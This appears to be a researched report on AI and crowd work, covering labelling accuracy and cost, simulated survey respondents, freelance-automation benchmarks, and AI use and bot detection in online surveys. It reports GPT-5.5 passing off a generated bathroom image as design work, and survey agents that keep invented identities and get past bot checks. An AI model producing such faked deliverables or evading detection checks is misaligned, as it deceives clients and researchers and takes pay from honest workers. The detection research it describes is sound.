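Models do worse on some tasks that demand precise labels in many languages. *Universal NER v2* (2026) covers 19 datasets in which annotators mark the names of people, places and organisations. The best of three models scored 0.497 on average, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.741 for agreement between people. Results were strong on one Greek dataset and poor on one Czech dataset. The researchers gave the models the same guidelines as the annotators and didn't tune the prompts, so a requester who tuned them could probably do better.

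Human labels can also be unreliable for languages with little text online. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other for some language pairs. But agreement stayed well below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions, particularly in low-resource languages. Requesters working in those languages may need better-trained annotators before comparing them with a model is worthwhile.

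On subjective tasks, an average can also hide disagreement between groups. Omar and colleagues used a dataset in which people of different ages, races, genders and education levels judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when tested against all annotators together, but three of them failed for Latinx annotators when the researchers tested each demographic group separately.

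Requesters who use people often discard minority views too, by keeping only the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that 42.6% of all disagreement in a well-known hate speech dataset concerns whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) deals with slurs that the groups they target have reclaimed. Attitudes to these slurs differ within the same community, so hiring one member of the group wouldn't solve the problem.

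For contested judgements, a varied crowd still has an advantage over models if the requester keeps every answer. Models tend to agree with each other more than people do, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that relying on them could hide useful disagreement. But this is a reason to choose annotators carefully and record who they are, which many requesters never did.

### How a few wrong labels distort statistics

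Labels can be very accurate and still lead to a false conclusion. For example, a study might use a model to label 1,000 posts from each of two political parties, where exactly 20% of each party's posts are angry. The model might find all the angry posts but also mark 2% of the first party's calm posts as angry, and 8% of the second's because it misreads that party's slang. Its labels would be 96% accurate, but the study would report that 21.6% of the first party's posts and 26.4% of the second's are angry, a statistically significant difference that doesn't exist. Labelling more posts with the same model would make the false result look more certain.

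In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labels from language models lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to redo 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. The tests missed real effects more often than they found false ones. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a dishonest researcher could find an effect for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed.

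For the 31% figure, a conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one the human reference labels gave, but Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that some of those labels were debatable. The models also dated from 2025 or earlier, and more capable models made fewer of these errors. Still, high accuracy did not eliminate these errors, and careful prompting hardly helped.

With just 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers found a false effect only about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Such a small sample will miss many real effects, but the lower rate of false findings is a good reason to keep paying people for some labels. Even so, a hundred careful labels per study would amount to only a small part of the work that crowds used to do.

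### When the model is the better buy

A requester who cares only about the result should use the model when

price of model labels + checking + (model errors × cost per error) < price of human labels + checking + (human errors × cost per error).

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares what people and a language model cost for labelling TikTok comments for hate speech. Workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, cost 8.3 cents per label, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. For 10,000 items, that is $830 for the workers and $11 for the model.

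Newer and stronger models can cost more, but usually not enough to matter. At the prices for Claude Fable 5.2 given earlier, an item with 500 tokens to read and a 10-token answer would cost 0.44 cents, or $44 for the batch. Price becomes an obstacle only when an expensive model processes a lot of text for each label. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates a cost of 36 cents per example for GPT-5.2 Pro at 10,000 tokens, not far below the 41 pence for labels from three crowd workers. A model on the requester's own hardware would have cost a quarter of a cent per example.

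Errors can matter more than the price per label. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that crowd workers judging whether "they" meant one person or several cost $40.98 per 100 examples but $59.82 per 100 correctly labelled ones.

The table below applies the inequality to 10,000 items at the Prolific and GPT-5.2 prices. The error rates are invented and deliberately unfavourable to the model, at 12% for the model and 8% for the workers. Checking costs $100 in each case. In the last column, the model labels everything and people relabel the 2,000 items where its confidence is lowest, which halves the model's errors.

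| | Model alone | Crowd workers alone | Model plus people on 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of labels | $11 | $830 | $177 |
| Checking | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Wrong labels | 1,200 | 800 | 600 |
| Total if an error costs 1 cent | $123 | $938 | $283 |
| Total if an error costs $5 | $6,111 | $4,930 | $3,277 |

An error might cost a cent if it puts a shoe in the wrong part of a shop's website, and $5 if it suspends an honest customer who then has to appeal. Of the options in the first two columns, the workers become the better choice once an error costs more than about $2.05, which is the $819 saved on labels divided by the 400 extra errors.

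If a language model makes no more errors than crowd workers, it is the better choice however much each error costs. Comparisons by Gilardi and colleagues and by Nakamura and colleagues suggest that models are already this accurate on many text tasks. If errors on those tasks are expensive, that is a reason to hire experts rather than crowd workers.

Splitting the labelling between models and workers is often the most sensible option when errors are expensive, but it leaves workers with only a fifth of the tasks. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which sending only uncertain items to people cut costs by 50% to 96%. It also cites evidence that people who see a model's label tend to defer to it, feel more confident and work no faster.

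*LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that a model and human checkers took 24 hours to do a job that would have taken people alone an estimated 69. Some of the time saved could come from checkers accepting labels they would not have chosen themselves. It would be safer to have people label the uncertain items without seeing the model's answer.

### When the answers have to come from people

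Replacing crowd workers with a language model doesn't work if the requester wants to know what people think. A survey collects the workers' own views, so there is no correct label for a model to find.

Some researchers and companies have tried to simulate survey respondents with language models, which is called silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model, including details such as age, race and politics, and ask it to answer as that person would. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2023, including a study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real people from a US election survey. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94.

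Simulated survey answers can match the human average while misrepresenting how much people's answers differ. Suppose half of 1,000 people rate a policy 1 out of 7 and the other half rate it 7. A model that answers 4 a thousand times gets the average exactly right but shows none of the disagreement. Real simulations are less extreme, but *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) describes earlier evidence that simulated answers vary systematically less than human ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites a related failure, in which synthetic samples matched human averages but misestimated how much answers changed with people's characteristics, which surveys are often run to measure.

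Accuracy also depends on who the model imitates. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement.

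Models seem to simulate survey answers less accurately when the questions are new. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, compared simulated answers with real polls. One simulation came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less familiar questions. Newer models did not fix this. The researchers' company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result, but the pattern makes sense. Pollsters have asked about presidential approval thousands of times, and models can learn from the published answers, whereas a new question has no published answers to learn from.

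Better models may well narrow these gaps, but researchers would still need to ask real people a new question to check the simulated answers. Requesters therefore have a lasting reason to pay for human survey answers.

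## How many whole freelance projects can AI agents complete?

Freelance clients usually want a finished product, such as an animated advert or a set of floor plans, and an AI system that labels data well may be unable to make one. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete 240 real projects, for which professionals charged about $144,000 in total. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, built the benchmark with the data vendor Scale AI.

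Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from Upwork's 64 categories of work and dropped those they couldn't test fairly, such as local photography, which needs a person on site, and tutoring, which means talking to the client. They posted a job on Upwork for each of the 43 remaining categories and hired freelancers to supply past work. The 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects, for an average of $41 each. Mazeika and colleagues then removed unsuitable projects, such as those in file formats they couldn't display, and added some from other sources. That left 240 projects in 23 categories, from architecture to data analysis.

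The median price of a project was $200 and the median time the professional took was 11.5 hours, but some projects cost over $10,000 or took more than 100 hours. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. All but ten projects are private so that developers can't train their models on them.

An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce everything the client asked for. Three people then compare its work with the professional's. They give it a 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, a 2 if it meets the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a 3 if it is better overall. The agent passes a project if at least two evaluators give its work a 2 or 3, and the automation rate is the share of projects it passes. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of 240 projects, or 2.5%.

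The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success, so wrongly rejected work is a bigger concern than wrongly accepted work.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By February 2026 the best score was still only 4.2%, from Claude Opus 4.6. A much bigger jump came in July. The newsletter Import AI (2026) listed the new scores as 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5.

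The 16.1% was provisional. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had judged only 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which works out at 38 of 240 projects.

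Fable 5 also leads the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. No one appears to have published a score for a later model, such as Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The best agents of late 2026 could probably beat 15.8%.

Some of the increase came from better testing. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) argued that the first evaluations probably understated what the models could do. Agents had one hour per project and little of the software the work required. They couldn't run Photoshop because the test computer used Linux. Agents that worked through text commands had to use a particular video generator that displayed text badly.

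By July the agents could work for up to 24 hours and use more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The spending limit had risen from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

Better models probably explain more of the rise than changes to the test set-up do. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored under 4% after the researchers had extended the time limit and added software. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 worked in the same set-up apart from the budget, and Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects.

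A $150 limit is high for projects that often cost a client $200 or less. If Fable 5 had spent the full amount every time, its 38 successes would have cost about $950 each, while professionals charged $600 on average. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished under the limit. Clients could lower it further by not using agents for the kinds of project they usually fail.

### A faked bathroom and other failures

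One client in the index wanted to redesign a bathroom and supplied a scanned plan from the property register, photos and measurements. The client asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images of the new room. Designers usually build a 3D model of the room before making such images, so that the images match the plan.

GPT-5.5 produced a misshapen 3D model with no surface textures. It used an image generator instead to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, which a client might have liked but a builder could not have worked from. Fable 5 produced the most accurate plan and the most detailed model of the three AI systems, but the Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept its work as finished.

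Human evaluators could catch the fake by opening the 3D file and inspecting the room's shape. The center also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human scores for earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, each more than twice the human figure, though it still ranked the models correctly. A client in a hurry could easily overrate the work as much as the AI judge did, at least until they had to use it.

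Failures in 2025 were often much cruder. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes included separating a singer's voice from the music, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

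Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so freelancers can't assume that long projects are safe from automation. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

### Clear briefs and few writing jobs

Brand and Burnham also point out that the projects are well defined and self-contained. The agent gets everything it needs at the start and delivers once. It never has to find out what a vague client wants or change the design after the client has seen a draft. They consider this setup more realistic for freelance work than for office work, since freelancers usually start with less background. Even if agents reached very high scores, Brand and Burnham would expect professionals to hand over more of the execution to AI and spend more time planning and checking,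 rather than be fully replaced.

The Remote Labor Index's choice of projects also understates how well AI does at other freelance work. The index contains a lot of design, video and audio because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, consists mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. In February 2026 the best model on GDPval matched or beat the professional's work 74% of the time, while the best score on the index was about 4%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because experts invented the GDPval tasks and those tasks are shorter. Still, a low score on 3D modelling and animation doesn't mean AI would do badly at freelance copywriting.

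Newer models still struggle with work that depends on judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but the researchers would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. They had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks were harder than Epoch AI's work as a whole. Epoch AI now partly automates that chart-making step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that those two models didn't meet the standard for employees either.

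### Upwork's test on simple jobs

Upwork staff tested agents on much easier work in *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that freelancers had already completed on the platform. According to Upwork, 90% of the jobs had budgets between $10 and $200. Upwork's chief technology officer wrote that jobs of this kind make up less than 6% of the platform's volume by dollar value (Rabinovich, 2025, *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*). Because they are so cheap, they must make up a larger share of jobs by number. They may also be the most exposed to AI. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less.

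For each job, an expert freelancer wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria. An agent completed the job only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. When it failed, a freelancer could explain what was wrong and let it try again.

| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 29% |
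| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71% |

The "up to 70%" in Rabinovich's title is GPT-5's relative gain from feedback. With feedback, GPT-5 completed 14 more jobs in every 100, but it still failed two-thirds of all jobs.

Upwork makes money when clients hire freelancers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need human help. Rabinovich writes that the result "validates our core thesis" that people and AI will work together, which is more than the test can support. Yi and colleagues compared a first attempt with a second one that followed feedback on each criterion. Some of the gain may have come from trying again, and an AI critic might have provided some of the same help, as it did in the later Remote Labor Index tests.

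The agents' own scores were probably too low, for much the same reason Brand and Burnham gave for the first Remote Labor Index results. Yi and colleagues gave them no web access, yet Upwork's sample jobs include copying bank listings from a website and finding marketing managers' contact details. The marking could also be strange. One client wanted a medical blog post and promised to supply the topic later, but the criteria required one exact title, so a good post with a different title would have failed. Claude Sonnet 4 completed only 17% of the translation jobs on its own, but there were just 12. A sample translation job required a PDF with the original's links, so some of these failures may have had little to do with language.

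In the other direction, Upwork's criteria ignored tone and style. Some of the jobs that counted as complete might therefore have disappointed the client.

Both tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of Upwork's jobs and 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects, while Gemini completed 19.9% and 0.8%. Each model's completion rate varied more than tenfold depending on which projects were chosen and how the work was marked.

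### From completed projects to lost jobs

A completion rate would be a poor forecast of lost jobs even if the test were perfect. The automation rate counts a $50 project and a $10,000 project equally. Manus successfully completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects were worth only $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value. The test also includes only projects that researchers could collect and evaluate, which may be very different from the ones clients buy most.

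Clients may also accept worse work if it is much cheaper. A café owner might choose a plain AI logo for $2 over a designer's better one for $200. Evaluators would fail the AI logo if it was clearly worse, but the designer would still have lost the sale.

Yi and colleagues give a simple formula for this choice:

expected net value = chance of success × value of the job to the client − cost.

Suppose an agent costs $2 and succeeds 40% of the time, while a freelancer costs $100 and succeeds 95% of the time. For a job worth $150 to the client, the agent's expected net value is $58 and the freelancer's is $42.50, so the client should choose the agent even though it will probably fail. The freelancer becomes the better choice once the job is worth more than about $178, which is the $98 difference in cost divided by the 0.55 difference in success rate.

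The formula leaves out the option of trying the agent first and hiring a freelancer only if it fails. When failures are easy to spot, this can make sense for expensive jobs too. It makes less sense when checking takes an expert's time, as it did with the bathroom model.

Freelancers can also lose work to other freelancers who use AI. If AI let each of ten designers complete twice as many projects, five of them could do all the work unless clients ordered more. This could happen even if the automation rate were zero, because a person would still deliver every project.

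## How much crowd work is already done by AI?

Microtask workers can use AI as freelancers do, but requesters often forbid it and rarely see it happen. Some workers paste in a chatbot's answers, while others may leave the whole task to a web agent. A worker who pastes answers still has to go through each task, but one who runs an agent could use many accounts at once and take places from other people.

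Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys and writing tasks, because academics run them and typed answers leave traces of AI use. Choosing a category for a photograph leaves far fewer traces, so we know much less about how often workers use a model to choose their labels.

### Workers who paste in AI answers

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), of the Swiss university EPFL, made the best-known early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. They based the estimate on keystrokes, which can show whether a worker typed or pasted a summary, and on a program that tries to tell AI-written text from human text.

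Summarising is a nearly ideal task for a chatbot because it requires reading a dense text but not offering an opinion. Veselovsky and colleagues warned that their figure might not apply to other tasks. In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a larger team that included them put usage at about 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI, or making it harder to use, cut usage by about half.

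Later estimates vary a lot, partly because researchers count different things. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45% of participants in a small trial on Prolific tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. Many may have had harmless reasons, such as looking up a word. Other cases were harder to explain innocently, including an answer containing the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

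*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used a stricter test on 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. The researchers picked out people who had pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answers required, then checked each case by hand. About 9% submitted answers that they probably hadn't written themselves, even though the studies tried to deter this. Some of those answers may have come from another person or a website instead of a chatbot.

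### A survey about drones

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between platforms. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid 250 people in the United States to answer questions about drones and privacy. The basic version paid $1.25 and was meant to take five minutes. Fifty people took it on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 98%.

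Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, if they pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or if they admitted using it. These criteria flagged four of the 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). With so small a sample, the true figure for Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, but chance can't explain such a wide gap between the platforms.

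The Mechanical Turk figure probably includes other kinds of bad work. Nineteen of the 49 workers admitted using AI, though some may have ticked that box at random. Twenty had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or using several accounts. Xu and Malkin couldn't distinguish workers who had asked a chatbot to fix their grammar from those who had asked it for an opinion about drones.

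AI doesn't seem to have made these workers faster, which it would need to do for a few workers to take over the tasks of many. Across the main versions of the survey, the suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, although a gap of that size could be chance. Only 67% of them correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph in the survey, compared with 91% of the others, even though ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all got it right when Xu and Malkin tried them. Many of the suspected users had probably left the writing to AI and clicked through the rest without reading. Most were on Mechanical Turk, so the platform may explain some of these differences.

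When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers, they still suspected at least 27.5% of using AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On Prolific, the number of suspected AI users fell from four to none when people were asked to agree not to use AI, but that change is too small to prove that asking works.

### What requesters have noticed

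*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models.

This is the share of researchers who had ever noticed AI use, not the share of answers that came from AI. Researchers who were worried about the problem were also more likely to take part. On the other hand, much AI use must go unnoticed. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had seen it, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

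Many of the signs the 44 researchers relied on were weak. Writing that sounded like AI was mentioned by 28 of them, and unusually fast answers by 28. But the suspected AI users in the drone survey were, if anything, slower than other people. Style is also an unreliable sign, since two people who read the drone answers disagreed with the copy-and-paste rule in the cases of 17 participants.

These judgements can cost workers money. When they thought answers were AI-generated, 25 of the 44 researchers excluded them from their data, 17 rejected the work and 17 blocked the worker. Some of those workers may have written the answers themselves in a polished style.

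### Agents that answer surveys alone

In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a test of an AI agent that completed online surveys by itself. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), the agent gave coherent answers, kept to one invented identity and got past nearly all existing checks. Each response cost about five cents.

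Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. At five cents each, they would have cost at most $2.60. So few would have been enough mostly because the polls were close, and 52 people lying about their voting plans could have had the same effect.

Westwood's experiment showed what an agent could do, but it didn't measure how many agents were already doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing one survey is much easier than lasting on a platform like Prolific, where an agent would have to keep up a believable account over many surveys. They also complain that Westwood kept the code private, so nobody can check the results, although publishing it would have helped anyone who wanted to cheat. One of the five authors works for Prolific,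 another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply, but their main point is still right.

Xu and Malkin found no sign of web agents among their 250 participants, but such agents weren't widely available in the summer of 2025. In February 2026 they tested commercial agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity on the drone survey, with 90 attempts each. Google's agent refused every time. Anthropic's completed the survey in 35 of its 90 attempts, but never when the survey asked for human answers only. Perplexity's completed it 28 times. In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent disclosed in its answers that AI had been involved.

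Such refusals and disclosures probably keep out some casual cheats, but they won't stop people who write more careful instructions or use other software. Researchers therefore have to measure the number of agents on the platform itself.

### Two counts of agents in 2026

Two research teams tried to measure how much crowd work AI already does in 2026 and got very different numbers. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, led the larger study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less everywhere else.

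Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the authors work for the company and a third used to advise it. Westwood turned down an invitation to take part, and objects that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

In a pilot test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, each used 25 times and one of them Prolific's own, so the tool might miss other kinds of agent. Even with no false alarms among 124 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so a platform where the tool flags 1% of responses may have no agents at all.

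Even the responses flagged on Mechanical Turk don't look like the work of modern AI, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When Gordon's team gave the same survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots beat the human respondents on nearly every measure and did far better than the flagged responses. Those probably came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades. If so, most of the 11% to 16% can't be used to judge whether recent AI is taking over crowd work.

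The second study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October. The researchers gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 893 respondents on seven platforms, to 211 people in person, and to a range of AI agents. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did, and counted anyone who failed at least one of these as a possible agent. The share of respondents who did so ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

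Both teams found by far the most trouble on Mechanical Turk and very little on Prolific, which makes it less likely that Prolific's good score in its own study was just due to its financial interest. The teams disagree about how bad Mechanical Turk was, and people who pasted in answers could explain much of the difference. Of the 41% who failed there, nearly all failed a test based on how they typed or pasted. Zhang and colleagues designed this test to allow for ordinary human habits, but they acknowledge that people who look up answers or paste text could fail their tests. The drone survey suggests that Mechanical Turk had a large number of such people.

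### Correcting for people who fail the tests

Some real people fail any test for AI, so the share of respondents who fail is higher than the share of agents if the test catches every agent. Zhang and colleagues' figures make it possible to correct for this. The share who fail is made up of the agents that the tests catch and the people who fail by mistake:

share failing = (share of agents × share of agents caught) + (share of people × share of people who fail).

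Suppose the tests catch every agent, and people fail 2.4% of the time. Solving for the share of agents on Prolific gives

(6% − 2.4%) ÷ (100% − 2.4%) = 3.7%.

In a group of 1,000 respondents, that means 37 agents and 963 people. The tests flag all 37 agents and about 23 of the people, 60 in total, or 6%. More than a third of the flagged respondents are therefore human, and a requester who refused to pay anyone flagged would wrongly deny payment to about 23 people.

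The table below applies the same correction to all seven platforms. The last column shows the results if 6% of people working from home fail the tests, rather than 2.4%.

| Platform | Respondents | Failed a test | Agents, if 2.4% of people fail | Agents, if 6% of people fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
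| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 14.5% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% | 37.2% |

The last column is quite plausible for Prolific. The 211 people answered in person, in sessions run by research assistants, so they had little chance to look things up or paste text, as people at home could. The five tests were also chosen partly because those same 211 people rarely failed them, so 2.4% is probably a little too low.

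Only 12 people failed on Prolific and five in person, and the difference between the two rates isn't statistically significant. Allowing for chance, the share of agents on Prolific could be anything from zero to about 8%. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study, overstates the evidence when it reports "significant penetration of AI bots in all major online survey platforms". The evidence supports that for Mechanical Turk and probably for several other platforms, but not for Prolific.

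The estimates could also be too low, because the tests may miss some agents. Outside experts built agents to avoid detection without knowing what the tests were, and the tests caught every one. But when people helped one commercial agent through the survey, the tests caught it only two-thirds of the time. If every agent on Prolific were that hard to catch, the estimate would rise from 3.7% to 5.6%.

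One agent passed all the tests, but its designer knew exactly what they were and could practise on the survey. If agents like that were common, no correction could reveal them, because they would look just like people who had passed. Zhang and colleagues think such agents are unlikely to be common. This one took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1.

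That offers some protection for now, but it may not last. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that AI has been getting cheaper very quickly, and this agent would break even if its cost fell roughly sixfold. Surveys with only standard checks lack even that protection, because Westwood's agent could answer them for five cents each.

Each successful agent takes a payment that would have gone to an honest worker. A requester who wants 200 respondents stops recruiting at 200, so if 3.7% of them are agents, about seven people miss out. The same calculation for Mechanical Turk gives 79 people, but many of the respondents counted in that figure were probably old-fashioned bots or people pasting text.

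### How doubt drives requesters away

Honest workers can lose much more than those seven places if requesters stop trusting the whole platform. Suppose a genuine answer is worth $1.50 to a researcher, who pays $1.20 for each response including fees. If 30% of responses are worthless and the researcher can't tell which, the average response is worth $1.05. That is less than the researcher pays, so the researcher is better off not running the survey, and honest workers lose the work.

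This can happen even if AI is bad at the task, as long as its answers look real. In Tchernichovski and Jacoby's example, an agent can write fluently about a shampoo, but it has never used any, so its answer is worth nothing to the manufacturer. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with hidden faults.

Whether researchers keep using crowd workers depends more on how many responses they believe are fake than on how many are. A researcher who thinks 30% are fake will leave even if the real share is 3%, and workers will lose tasks even though AI has done hardly any of them. Such beliefs can spread on thin evidence. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) warned that bots may have reached experiments that time people's reactions to the millisecond, based on several odd-looking participants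 out of 39.

Researchers have overestimated the number of bots before. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a claim that bots gave 97% of the responses in one dataset. Justin Sulik, a researcher who helped write a rebuttal, thought 5% to 10% junk was more realistic for online data in general.

Contaminated data is still a good reason for concern. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents who failed the tests were much more accepting of using AI to answer surveys. They made Mechanical Turk workers as a whole look more tolerant of it than the people tested in person, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded them. Without the tests, a researcher would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what people think.

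Checking costs money as well. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* estimates that if 9% of participants cheat undetected, measured effects can appear 10% smaller, and a study may need up to 30% more participants to detect them. This could create more paid work for a while, if researchers have the budget. Stricter identity checks, such as video monitoring, would add to the cost and drive away people with reason to avoid being identified, including undocumented workers.

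Requesters who lose trust in one platform can move to another, in which case crowd work as a whole may not shrink. Long before ChatGPT, many academics left Mechanical Turk (which Amazon has since closed) for Prolific because of bad data. Prolific encourages such moves. Its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, wrote that a good respondent costs $8.26 on platforms that recruit their own participants and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels. Prolific recruits its own participants, so it benefits from the comparison, but requesters who believe these figures will pay more per person for better answers.

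Other requesters may stop using crowds altogether. *Public opinion trends in American society* quotes Westwood's suggestion that social scientists rely less on unverified online surveys and return to face-to-face interviews, student samples and official records. One researcher surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues already preferred a small in-house group whose work could be checked regularly. This is weak evidence of falling demand because it comes from advice and stated preferences, not spending records. Only six of the 127 researchers who discussed how AI affects their data mentioned the need for other ways to collect it.

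Another researcher in the same survey wrote that if AI output is good enough, "there is no reason to crowdsource in the first place". A requester who discovers that workers already paste answers from a chatbot could reach the same view.

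## Why did Amazon close Mechanical Turk?

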